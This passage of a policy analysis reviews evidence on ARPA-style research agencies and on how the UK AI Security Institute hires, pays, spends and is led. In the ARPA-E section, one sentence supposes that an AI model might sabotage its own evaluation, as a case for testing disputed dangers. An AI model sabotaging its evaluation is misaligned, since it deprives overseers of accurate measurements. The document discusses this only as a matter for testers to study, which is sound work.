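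| Patent | +8.9 points | A fall, weakly significant |
| Repeat awards from the programme | No effect | A rise, weakly significant |

These estimates are imprecise. The p-value for the first one, 0.019, implies a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 21 points. The difference between the two kinds of competition is larger, at 20 points, partly because the estimate for conventional awards was negative (−8.6 points), which could easily be noise. It's safer to conclude that open awards helped than to estimate how much better they were than conventional ones.

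Open competitions attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, so differences between applicants could explain the results. But Howell and colleagues found that among 507 firms that had first tried the conventional competitions, winning an open one still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, winners of the more loosely worded competitions later patented more than winners of the narrow ones. Award size doesn't explain the result either, because open awards were smaller, at about $50,000 compared with $150,000 for conventional ones.

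Conventional awards had no detectable positive effect on contracts, investment or patents between 2003 and 2016 either, before they had to compete with open awards. The programme's second-stage awards, worth $300,000 to $2 million, also had no detectable effect. Rathje worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in its reform looking good, but the study reports so many failures in the same programme that it is hard to dismiss as promotion.

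The outcomes are also only indirect measures of better defence. A later contract shows that some part of the military wanted to buy from the firm, possibly for a different technology, but not that the purchase was useful.

An AI institute could apply this result when it pays outsiders to invent better tests. It doesn't know which methods will work, so it has good reason to let applicants choose the question. But small Air Force awards probably had large effects because they could lead to funding from the biggest research budget in the world. A start-up with an award could show investors that a huge customer was interested. An institute that buys little can't offer that prospect, so its open competitions might produce good ideas without attracting much private money.

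The Air Force study compared two competitions that used the same review process and differed mainly in how tightly officials specified what they wanted. It therefore provides no evidence on at-risk spending or exemptions from procurement rules, the two purchasing freedoms people usually have in mind when they praise the vaccine programmes.

### How ARPA-E chooses and stops projects

ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, lets its staff extend, shrink or end projects after funding them. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal records to study how staff used this power. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early research results than other projects that ended up a similar size.

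Goldstein and Kearney take this as evidence that active management limits the damage from risky bets. This is plausible because the staff seem to have cut the weaker projects. But the cuts may also have caused some of the weakness, since a team that plans for three years and gets two will probably produce less than a team that planned for two. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare projects that were doing equally well until staff cut some of them for a reason unrelated to performance, such as a manager leaving.

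*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers how the agency picks projects. Reviewers score the proposals, but programme directors can overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney found that directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. For example, a director would tend to prefer a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 to one with scores of 3, 3 and 3, although both average 3.

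This use of discretion did not significantly reduce the agency's short-term performance. That does not prove that discretion works, because a study can miss a real loss, and the rare successes that would justify a portfolio of high-risk projects take years to appear. Nobody knows how the proposals that directors rejected would have performed with ARPA-E funding, either.

In 2020, Anna Goldstein and colleagues compared start-ups that ARPA-E had funded with rejected applicants and similar clean-energy firms. The funded firms patented more. They did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than the other clean-energy start-ups. ARPA-E chose the firms it thought most promising, so even their advantage in patents may partly reflect good selection. This kind of comparison also cannot separate the effect of ARPA-E's management from the effect of its money.

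So the statistical case for the ARPA model is weaker than the model's reputation suggests. The studies describe the managers' practices in detail, and those practices look sensible, but none of the studies compares active management with a hands-off approach to otherwise similar projects. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) also concluded that the agency's distinctive features are neither necessary nor sufficient for success.

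An AI institute could adopt the directors' preference for disagreement when it decides what to test. If one specialist thinks a model might be able to sabotage its own evaluation and two others think the idea is silly, averaging their opinions would put the test near the bottom of the list. But a cheap test of a danger only one expert believes in may be worth more than another test of something everyone already expects.

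### Access has no causal evidence at all

None of these studies is about access to industry, the feature an AI institute depends on most. Nobody has randomly varied how a state body asks for a company's technology, or found a cutoff that gives some bodies access and others none. The evidence on leadership is also thin. Part of the effect that Best and colleagues found for organisations in Russia may come from good chiefs, but they didn't separate the chief's effect from that of the rest of the workplace.

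Access would be hard to study because so few companies build frontier models. Suppose an institute dealt with six companies and randomly chose three to get its most experienced testers, while the other three got newcomers. The clearest possible result would be that the first three share their next models and the others refuse. But there are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if three companies were going to share regardless of who tested them, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the institute had picked exactly those three. Any weaker result would be easy to attribute to luck.

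If a testing law covered only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, researchers could compare models just above the cutoff with models just below it. Companies might undermine this comparison by keeping some models slightly under the cutoff, much as a biased judge would undermine the Air Force study. But a cluster of models there would at least show that companies wanted to avoid the tests.

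Institutes could learn more about the features they do control. Buck (2022), in *Advice for New Scientific Funders (ARPA-H, ARIA, NSF TIP, etc.)*, urged new research agencies to build variation into their work from the start, so that they wouldn't reach their fifth or tenth year unsure whether they had made any difference. A small institute would probably learn little from copying the Mexican pay experiment, because the estimate of hires had a margin of about 11 points either way even with 350 job offers. With 50 offers, the margin would be about 28 points.

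An institute could more practically have two teams test the same model independently, and repeat this with different pairings. If one team kept finding dangerous abilities that the others missed, the institute would have its own measure of how much hiring matters and would learn how much its single-team tests had been missing.

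## Histories of ARPA and its copies

Histories of DARPA and the agencies that copied it are more useful than the statistical studies for understanding how such agencies are managed, because they follow particular decisions from start to finish.

### A programme from proposal to handover

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who specialised in programming languages, joined DARPA as a programme manager in 2011. She wanted to know whether mathematical proof could produce software that hackers couldn't take over, and proposed to test this on drones in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems.

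A DARPA manager with an idea has to persuade the head of their office and then the agency's director. No panel of outside scientists votes on the proposal. In the pitch, the manager answers questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, who was director in the mid-1970s. These include what the manager is trying to do, in plain words; how people do it today; who would care if it succeeded; and what tests along the way would show whether it is working.

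DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so the manager invites bids and picks teams from universities and companies. The teams work under ordinary contracts, grants or other transaction agreements.

Fisher's programme ran in three phases of about 18 months each. A separate team of hackers attacked the drones, and at first took control easily. In a later test on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, they had six weeks and access to part of the aircraft's computer, but couldn't break into the critical systems. Without results like these, a manager can drop a team at the end of a phase, and the director can end the whole programme. Fisher had left by the time of the helicopter test, and two other managers finished the work.

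After a successful test, a technology enters service only if some part of the Army, Navy or Air Force pays for the remaining development out of its own budget, which it plans about two years ahead. A DARPA programme that ends without such a user can leave a working prototype that nobody has the money to finish. People in defence research call this gap between prototype and service the valley of death.

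### What is law and what is custom

The Defense Secretary created ARPA, now called DARPA, by directive in 1958. Congress later gave it special powers, but much of what people admire about the agency comes from habit rather than law.

| Feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Hiring experts outside civil service rules, at higher pay | A 1998 statute |
| Short terms | The same statute allows four years plus two more; replacing most managers within about five years is custom |
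| Other transaction agreements | A 1989 statute, which Congress extended to prototypes in 1993 |
| Managers choosing teams without a peer panel's approval | Custom |
| Milestones and early cancellation | Custom, written into each agreement |
| Transfer to a military user | Mostly custom and negotiation |

The dates in the table suggest that DARPA's legal powers don't fully explain its success. Its computer network, the ancestor of the internet, was running by 1969, and its first stealth aircraft flew in 1977, before the agency had either the special hiring law or other transaction agreements. These powers may matter more now, because technology companies pay far better than the government and many of them avoid federal contracts. But a country that copied only the statutes would be copying powers that DARPA didn't have for its first thirty years.

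### Finding a military user

Stealth technology is an example of a successful transfer from DARPA to the Air Force. DARPA's leaders wanted the Air Force to share the cost of a test aircraft that radar could barely see. The Air Force feared this would take money from its new F-16 fighter, so the Pentagon's research chief had to win over the Air Force's top general. The Air Force ordered an operational version, the F-117, within a year of the first test flight.

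Nobody knows how typical this is. The Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology* counted more than 120 DARPA products or technologies in fielded military systems over forty years, about three a year overall and about five a year in the final decade, and called this an excellent record. A federal audit, the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), found several successful transfers, but also found that DARPA defined and recorded its results too inconsistently to calculate a reliable transfer rate for the 150 programmes it had completed in five years.

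Dividing the two figures gives a very rough idea of scale. DARPA completed 150 programmes in five years, or 30 a year, and at the Potomac Institute's best rate about five technologies a year reached the field:

5 ÷ 30 ≈ 17%.

The two counts come from different periods, and one programme can produce several technologies, so the real share could be quite different. It also depends on how a transition is defined. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported one case in which GAO recorded a failed transition because the programme's funding had ended, although the work was also labelled "follow-on development".

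GAO studied ten programmes in detail and linked successful transfer to four factors: military or commercial demand, lasting DARPA interest in the research area, active work with potential users, and clear technical goals that the team met. Two of the four depend heavily on people outside DARPA. The auditors also complained that DARPA treated transfer as a secondary priority, according to Defense One's *GAO* (2015). The Pentagon replied that transfer was a "key focus" and pointed out that DARPA's director had told a specialist office to support it in 2013.

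Other defence programmes give priority to users' needs. GAO reported in 2013 that programmes set up to move technology into use claimed an average success rate of over 70%, although about a quarter of their projects went to places such as test centres for further development. In another programme, which funds technology that is nearly ready, military users had promised future money for 88 of the 175 projects funded in 2011, and GAO found that half of the first 44 completed projects had reached users. Both rates are much higher than 17%, but these programmes start with more mature technology. A body that funded only what customers had already asked for would probably have a high transfer rate, but it would be unlikely to invent something as new as the internet.

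### Homeland security and intelligence

Congress created HSARPA, the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency, in 2002 as part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The law closely modelled it on DARPA, giving it DARPA's special hiring powers and authorising a $500 million fund for its director to run. The department could also use other transaction agreements. But the officials above HSARPA kept control of most of the research money. A reorganisation in 2006 moved most of the work into six subject divisions and left HSARPA with a small share for risky projects. Later reorganisations reused the name for a body much closer to an ordinary research office.

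HSARPA also had no obvious customer. The department's agencies, such as the Coast Guard and the border service, mostly wanted equipment they could use soon. Many of the people who would have used HSARPA's inventions worked for city police and fire departments, which had their own budgets. People who study ARPA-style agencies usually count HSARPA as the failed copy. It had real legal powers, including the freedom to hire well, but too little money to do much with them.

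IARPA, the equivalent agency for American intelligence, began work in 2007 and has stayed closer to the ARPA model. Its managers serve short terms and it has no laboratories of its own. It often gives several teams the same problem and has independent testers score them. From 2011 it ran a forecasting tournament in which five groups of researchers estimated the probabilities of hundreds of world events. After two years, one group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four, which few public bodies would have done on the basis of scores. But the intelligence agencies were slow to adopt the winning methods in their ordinary analysis, even though they had good reason to want better forecasts and the research came from their own side of government. Much of IARPA's other work is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this slow uptake was typical.

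### Energy and health

Congress authorised ARPA-E in 2007, but it received no money until the stimulus package of 2009. It copied ARPA's short terms, milestones and power to cancel, and its director reports straight to the Energy Secretary. It lacked a government customer, because the Energy Department doesn't buy power stations for the country the way the Defense Department buys fighter aircraft. Teams with a new battery therefore have to persuade private investors and electricity companies to back it. ARPA-E tried to make up for this by hiring advisers who help each team plan how to reach the market.

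In 2017 the National Academies judged that ARPA-E was making progress and did not need reform. About half of its projects had published in peer-reviewed journals, roughly a quarter had attracted further funding, and 13% had produced patents. None had yet transformed the energy industry, but the National Academies thought six years was too soon to expect that. They warned that pressure for quick successes could damage the agency. This is sensible advice for a young research funder, but it makes it hard to say when the agency could fairly be called a failure.

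ARPA-H, founded in 2022, applies the model to health. Congress wrote some of DARPA's customs into law, including three-year terms for programme managers. The agency is formally part of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, but its director answers to the health secretary. This arrangement is meant to protect it from the Institutes' slower peer review.

Its leadership has been less stable than its legal position. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the first director, Renee Wegrzyn, a former DARPA manager, less than two and a half years after her appointment. Alicia Jackson, who had also worked at DARPA, took over later that year, and the agency's programmes continued. In September 2026 the agency announced $62 million for an AI agent to help care for people with heart disease, which could open a route to approval for other medical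 AI, according to *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care* (Hughes, 2026). ARPA-H (2026) described the programme as the world's first attempt to build clinical AI for cardiovascular care that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised.

The health department contains both that regulator and Medicare, the public insurer for older people. This gives ARPA-H a better chance than ARPA-E of finding a user within its own department, but neither body has to adopt what ARPA-H funds. ARPA-H is only four years old, so its record consists mostly of work it has started but not finished.

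### Britain's version

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in January 2023. By one account, it was the country's second attempt to draw on DARPA. Emily Darlington, an MP who helped set up the Technology Strategy Board, now called Innovate UK, told a hearing in September 2025 that the board's founders had also studied DARPA and tried to build in risk, but that the appetite for risk had not lasted. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records the hearing, at which ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, and its outgoing chief executive, Ilan Gur, described how the agency works.

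ARIA's programme directors serve three to five years. Each publishes a thesis about an overlooked opportunity, asks for criticism, and then seeks Gur's approval for a budget. Outside reviewers comment on proposals, but a director can pass over a famous professor they recommend and fund a postdoctoral researcher whose idea fits better. Directors review every project each quarter. The first to launch a programme decided within six months that two projects weren't what they had seemed, and moved to shut them down. Committee members doubted that three years was enough for difficult science, since some teams would barely have their apparatus working by then. Clifford replied that if nobody else wanted to fund a line of work after three to five years, ARIA had failed to interest the people who might use it.

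ARIA has more freedom over money than most public bodies. Ministers and the Treasury approved one business case for the whole agency, so it doesn't need permission for each programme. It draws cash as needed, and Clifford said the Treasury had not used these withdrawals to reopen decisions. The Vaccine Taskforce, by comparison, had to take every contract to four ministers.

ARIA differs greatly from DARPA. It had £1 billion over five years, which works out each year at about a fifteenth of DARPA's $4 billion annual budget. It aims for breakthroughs in almost any field and, unlike DARPA, has no military to buy them. Gur presented the broad mandate as an advantage in recruiting, and the results partly support him. All eight of the first directors produced a programme, and seven foreign organisations had set up British subsidiaries to take part in ARIA's work. These are signs of interest from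 researchers and investors, but they don't show whether users are interested.

One director, David Dalrymple, did look for users early. His programme, which is related to Fisher's work on drones, aims to give mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave when it controls physical equipment. He sought out industries that would gain from such guarantees, and the University of Birmingham is now working with AstraZeneca to find out whether the methods could let AI control the manufacture of medicines.

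MPs were more worried about ARIA's pace. It had reportedly spent only £16.5 million on research in two years and had almost £600 million left. Gur said this was expected, because the agency had committed about £400 million to programmes that would spend it gradually. Clifford said the biggest delay came from long notice periods. The law required a finance chief before the agency could exist, and the person chosen had to work out her notice at her previous job.

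### Exemptions and accountability

Other transaction agreements exempt an American agency from most procurement rules one agreement at a time, while ARIA's exemption applies to the whole agency. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* excluded ARIA from the definition of a contracting authority, so it can buy research or equipment without the usual public tender. The procurement law that has since replaced those rules also exempts ARIA, along with MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

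ARIA is also exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a public body for its records. This exemption drew more objections in Parliament. According to a House of Lords briefing on the bill, MPs generally welcomed the agency but questioned its mandate, composition and accountability, particularly the information exemption. Labour and Liberal Democrat peers then proposed changes that would have put ARIA under both sets of rules (House of Lords, *Amendments to be Moved on Report*), but neither change became law.

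Critics of ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law argue that a body spending public money on risky and sometimes controversial ideas needs more outside scrutiny than most, and that DARPA manages to operate under America's equivalent law. Successive British governments have replied that answering requests would slow down a deliberately small agency, and that there are other checks, including annual accounts and the National Audit Office. Clifford added that ARIA publishes far more than the law would require, and that he prefers this to an agency that answers requests but volunteers little.

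ARIA is exempt from the UK's Freedom of Information Act, but it has been open about some of its work. When its research on cooling the climate attracted public anger and a good deal of misinformation, it published the proposals and contracts. It also set up a committee of outside experts who can't stop a project but can voice concerns in public without asking permission, a clever arrangement that makes them harder to ignore. But an agency that decides what to publish can leave out its abandoned options and internal doubts, which are often what journalists are looking for. DARPA operates without such an exemption, which suggests that ARIA's is convenient but not necessary.

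### The chair who joined Anthropic

At the same hearing, the MP Kit Malthouse asked what would stop a programme director from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. Gur said that ARIA was still writing a policy and did not expect any director to leave for at least another 18 months.

On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair since 2022, intended to join Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In August they agreed that he could do both jobs if he took no part in decisions that might benefit the company. His new job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers that the two roles created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria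 chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him as saying that he did not want his job to distract from ARIA's work.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), told the committee that Clifford would stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. Until then, ARIA would agree no partnerships with Anthropic and would report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working. The minister also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts.

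The damage was probably limited, because ARIA's board doesn't choose programmes. Freedom of information law probably wouldn't have exposed the arrangement sooner, since nobody outside knew to ask about it and public bodies have 20 working days to answer. The episode shows how much the model depends on people who move between government and industry. Officials thought the conflict was manageable, and the chair gave up the post within a week of the public finding out.

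Fisher, who began the drone programme at DARPA, now runs ARIA. In September 2026 she defended ARIA's partnerships with American companies to a House of Lords committee. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports her view that keeping science firms in Britain is "not only Aria's responsibility". The agency was recruiting a third group of directors to start in May 2027.

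| Agency | Copied from DARPA | Missing or different | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA | Special hiring, flexible agreements | Control of its budget, a settled customer | Lost most of its role within a few years |
| IARPA | Short terms, competing teams | Much of the work is secret | Strong measurement, slow adoption |
| ARPA-E | Short terms, milestones, cancellation | A department that buys the results | Good early signs in 2017, no transformation |
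| ARPA-H | Short terms, flexible agreements | A committed buyer, stable leadership at first | Too young to judge |
| ARIA | Short terms, directors' choice, early closure | A defence mission, a buyer, a large budget | Strong recruitment, slow spending, a conflict of interest |

### Freedom, customers or protection

The histories only partly support the usual explanation for DARPA's success, which is that it gives good managers freedom. Managers at IARPA and ARIA stopped weak projects faster than a committee easily could. But ARPA-E had not transformed an industry, although its managers had similar freedom, and DARPA's own managers have never been as free as is often claimed. According to *The DARPA Model*, a collection of studies of the agency, the Pentagon's research chief made DARPA transfer its second-largest early programme, on missile defence, to the Army, which dismayed some DARPA managers.

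Having a committed customer seems to explain better why some inventions get used. A committed customer is an organisation that agrees early to adopt a technology if it works, and sets aside money or people to do so. The Air Force did this for stealth. GAO has urged the Pentagon to make such commitments more routine, with written transition agreements and money reserved for the handover, but the Pentagon resisted reserving the money.

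Yet some of DARPA's most valuable work had no such customer. It built its computer network largely for its own researchers. Gur reminded MPs that DARPA had also funded messenger RNA technology about a decade before the pandemic made it valuable. Requiring a customer therefore makes a project more likely to succeed but less likely to produce something unexpected. That is a poor tradeoff for an agency that looks for breakthroughs, but it may be a good one for an AI institute, because its test results are of little use unless a company or a ministry has decided beforehand what it will do about a bad one.

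Political protection is the third candidate, and HSARPA is the best evidence for it, because it had the legal powers but lost the budget. Protection can also come from outside the parent department. Congress kept ARPA-E alive even though President Trump's first administration proposed abolishing it in every budget it wrote, and the Energy Department withheld $91 million of the agency's money in 2017, which GAO ruled illegal. In Britain, the science department firmly defended ARIA over its climate research, but the government broke up that department in July 2026 and ministers had to explain the decision to the Lords (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). ARIA moved to a new department and carried on. The law that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it during its first ten years, and this is probably more valuable than a minister's support.

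Protection kept these agencies alive, but it can't explain what they did while they survived. Stealth had an agency with wide discretion, funding from the Air Force and the backing of the Pentagon's leaders, so the most celebrated success fits each explanation equally well.

### Too few agencies

There are only six agencies to compare, and three explanations could combine in eight ways even if each were a simple yes-or-no feature. The agencies are also not independent cases, because Wegrzyn, Jackson and Fisher all came from DARPA and Gur helped to set up ARPA-E. If ARIA cancels projects promptly, this could be because of its design or because its leaders learned the habit elsewhere. The same design might therefore work differently for a government that has no such people to hire.

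The agencies' different ages also make them hard to compare. DARPA has had 68 years to produce a few famous inventions, and writers naturally study those. A fair comparison would be between ARIA and the young DARPA of 1961, which had not yet helped create the internet. It had recently lost its space programmes to NASA, and about half of its staff had left for NASA or returned to the armed services.

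Histories are still the best evidence on how these agencies work, because only they show events such as a general being persuaded or a manager ending a grant. But historians write mostly about successful agencies, and the records of failed ones are mostly organisation charts. There are many books about DARPA, while HSARPA appears mainly in a few pages of accounts of other agencies. Nobody interviewed HSARPA's managers in the way that Fuchs interviewed DARPA's. They may well have phoned rival laboratories, set hard milestones and stopped weak projects too, in which case those habits matter less than the books about DARPA imply.

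## How the UK AI Security Institute hired, spent and was led

The British government modelled its AI institute partly on the Vaccine Taskforce and gave it more money than most bodies of its kind. The institute's record is therefore a good test of whether outside experts, freedom to spend and a leader close to the Prime Minister also help a state body that examines AI models. The institute differed most from ordinary government practice in how it hired.

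### What the 2023 taskforce copied

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. The companies whose models the institute would test therefore seem to have helped persuade the government to create it.

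In 2023, Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new AI taskforce, much as Johnson's government had chosen a biotechnology investor to chair the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020. Coleman and Lawrence's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* describes the AI taskforce as modelled on the vaccine one, but the two differed in several ways.

| | Vaccine Taskforce, 2020 | AI taskforce, 2023 |
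|---|---|---|
| Chair | Biotechnology investor | Technology investor |
| Chair reported to | Prime Minister | Prime Minister and technology secretary |
| Money | Three-year limit of £5.3 billion at first | £100 million at first |
| Task | Secure vaccines and build up British manufacturing | Safety research, new public-sector uses of AI, stronger British AI |
| Offer to companies | Orders and advance payments | Expert testing |
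| What happened to it | Ministers split it up in 2022 | Became a permanent institute after seven months |

The AI taskforce started with £100 million, about 2% of the vaccine team's budget, which made sense because it wasn't buying a product for the whole population. In the founding paper, the UK government described this as more funding for AI safety than any other country provided, but only part of it was for testing. The taskforce also had to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. Those two jobs stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when the safety researchers became the institute in November 2023.

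Making the body permanent meant it wouldn't lose its contacts and experience as the Vaccine Taskforce had. But a permanent institute has to keep recruiting, which is a problem an emergency unit doesn't have.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. The institute at first recruited partly in this way, advertising in January 2024 for research engineers and testing-team leaders on the government's ordinary jobs website, according to WiredGov. The institute's *Third progress report*, from early 2024, reported 23 new researchers since October, as well as leaders recruited from DeepMind and Oxford.

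The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* explains that the civil service can legally make exceptions to open competition if its needs justify them. The commission, which independently regulates civil service recruitment, told departments in an August 2024 letter that they could approve exceptions of up to two years themselves for less senior posts (Civil Service Commission, 2024). For posts at Pay Band 2 or above, they need the commission's approval. Pay Band 2 is the level of a director in an ordinary department.

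High pay can put a fairly junior specialist above that threshold. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) says that the band can reflect salary as well as the grade of the job. A research engineer may therefore need the same approval as a senior manager. An institute that raised salaries to compete with companies would have slowed its own hiring unless the regulator changed the procedure.

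The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (January 2026) describes how the commission simplified approvals for the institute's appointments. The institute approached the commission in 2024, and DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The commission then piloted "class approvals", which let the institute make several appointments of one type without seeking permission for each person. In return, the institute had to stay within set limits on the roles, give candidates technical and behavioural interviews, and report whom it had hired. The commission monitored the results, raised the number of exceptions it allowed, and later offered the arrangement to other organisations.

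The institute used this freedom to hire 15 of the 33 people on the commission's list for mid-2025, including a head of testing, a head of alignment (research on making AI behave as intended), several software engineers and a chief information security officer. All 15 had temporary 24-month appointments. The other 18 were seconded to other programmes, including 12 lawyers who went to the competition regulator. The institute probably hired more than 15 people this way, because the list leaves out lower pay bands and names withheld for confidentiality.

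These documents explain unusually clearly how a special hiring power works, but they don't show how much difference it made. Most of the first 23 researchers must have arrived before the pilot began, so class approvals can't explain the institute's early success in recruiting. Prestige, the mission and Hogarth's contacts could all have attracted people under the ordinary rules. A better test would compare how long candidates waited for offers, and how many accepted, before and after the pilot began.

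The commission says that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, but it doesn't say how long the institute takes to hire them. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page describes one or two skills tests and two to four interviews for technical roles, including a conversation with the leadership, so a week seems unlikely. Careful selection probably matters more to a testing body than saving a few days, though the Mexican experiment suggests that slow employers can lose candidates before making them an offer.

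The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. This greatly widens the pool of technical candidates, but security vetting partly narrows it again. Not every job needs vetting, but security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Researchers who have just arrived from abroad may therefore have to wait years to see secret information, although access to it was one of the main reasons for having a government body test AI.

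### Pay and tours of duty

Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to the New York Times. This is very high for the civil service, but the newspaper reports that many staff had turned down packages worth several million dollars at AI companies.

The institute's maximum pay is about a tenth of the $2 million a researcher might be offered elsewhere, and raising it by a third would close less than 4% of the gap. The same rise would probably matter more to engineers and academics whose best alternative pays £150,000 or £200,000, and an institute needs many of them too.

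The institute pays its higher salaries by adding a "technical talent allowance" to base pay. Its 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base pay. Someone with a £75,000 base salary and a £70,000 allowance would therefore receive a contribution of about £21,700, compared with about £42,000 on a base salary of £145,000. This makes the allowance a cheaper way for the government to compete on take-home pay, which is presumably what young researchers compare.

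Several employees described their time at the institute to the New York Times as a "tour of duty". This helps explain why they accept the pay cut, since giving up a large salary is much easier for two years than for a career. They also get early access to several companies' models, the chance to publish, and freedom from having to help sell a product. The pay cut may also be partly an investment, since researchers may learn things at the institute that no single company could teach, and so become more valuable to companies afterwards.

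Two-year terms are shorter than those at DARPA or ARIA. If the institute had 100 technical staff, all on two-year terms, and none stayed on, it would have to replace 50 a year. If half served a second term, the average stay would be three years and it would have to replace about 33 a year. Some staff have other kinds of contract, so the real number may be lower. The first appointments on the 2025 list will end around spring 2027, and the share renewed will be a good test of whether people use these terms to move into public service or just to take a break from industry.

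The institute's technical staff had grown to over 100 by 2026. The New York Times gives about 100 employees in total, which is probably too low because the institute counts policy and operations staff separately. The Vaccine Taskforce brought in outsiders faster, but it was recruiting for short jobs during a national emergency.

High turnover isn't necessarily bad for a body that studies such a fast-moving technology. An engineer who left an AI company five years ago would know little about how companies train models today. It takes longer to learn which officials can act on a warning, but that knowledge goes out of date more slowly. The institute therefore probably needs short terms for many of its researchers and long terms for the people who deal with the rest of government.

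### Budget, computing power and grants

The published figures for the institute's money describe different things, and only one of them is an annual budget.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| £100 million | The taskforce's initial funding, announced in 2023 |
| The 2024–25 amount, repeated every year to 2030 | A promise in the founding paper, if the institute could show that it still needed the money |
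| £66 million a year | The institute's own figure in 2026 |
| £360 million | Total government backing reported in May 2026, over an unstated period |

The £66 million comes from the AI Security Institute's *About* page. At that rate, £360 million would last about five and a half years. The government promised the institute money to 2030, a longer horizon than most government programmes have. This must have made it easier to recruit, but the promise is weak because the government can decide the money is no longer needed.

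Researchers' salaries take up a small part of the budget. If 100 technical staff each earned £145,000, and the institute paid pension contributions on the whole amount, they would cost about £19 million a year before payroll taxes, which is less than 30% of £66 million. The rest has to cover leaders, other staff, computing, grants and outside contracts. The institute could still afford to pay its best researchers a good deal more, and civil service pay policy probably limits their pay more than the budget does.

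The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. That figure is the value of national machines shared with other researchers, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, so it is not part of the institute's budget. Priority access lets the institute run large tests without buying a supercomputer or waiting behind university researchers.

This arrangement may help explain why the institute has done without the purchasing freedoms that people admire in the vaccine programmes. DSIT's accounting officer system statement (2026), which sets out who can commit the department's money, lists ARIA as a separate public body but not the institute, because the institute was part of the department itself. The Treasury set the permanent secretary's spending limits, and the permanent secretary passed authority to directors general and then to directors.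 Projects with lifetime costs of £100 million or more counted as major and faced closer oversight.

The institute is funded like an ordinary Whitehall unit. It has no founding law, so it lacks ARIA's exemption from public tendering, and the statement doesn't mention a fast track like the one for vaccine contracts. The institute's record is therefore evidence that a government body can expand and test models without special purchasing rules, at least if another part of government supplies the computers. It doesn't show how the institute would have done with more freedom.

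The institute's at-risk spending is mainly grants for outside research. It says it can award more than £15 million. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, offers up to £1 million per grant and up to £5 million in computing access, as Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) reports. The project's outside advisers include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

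Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn against going much further towards becoming a research funder, because they think the institute's technical staff are its most critical asset and should not be overstretched. The argument has some force, since the best people to read proposals and follow the work are also the best testers. But research on testing is where the ARPA model fits AI best. A sensible compromise would be to hire a few programme managers to run the grants, with the power to stop weak projects, so that the testers can concentrate on testing.

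### Three directors in three years

Hogarth chaired the taskforce from 2023 and was still the institute's chair in May 2026. The people below him changed more often.

| Role | Holder | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Oliver Ilott | From the founding to autumn 2025 |
| Interim director | Adam Beaumont | Autumn 2025 to August 2026 |
| Director | Henry de Zoete | From August 2026 |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Until the end of September 2026 |

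Ilott left for a more senior AI post at DSIT. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described his appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser, replaced him, and that Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer.

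The institute has kept much of its knowledge despite apparently unstable leadership, including most of a year under an interim director, because the same people keep reappearing. De Zoete had helped set the institute up. Burnikell had been head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and had worked in the government's Covid-19 Taskforce before that, according to an official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Ilott now runs a new taskforce in the same office as the institute. Outsiders may still find it hard to work out whom to call.

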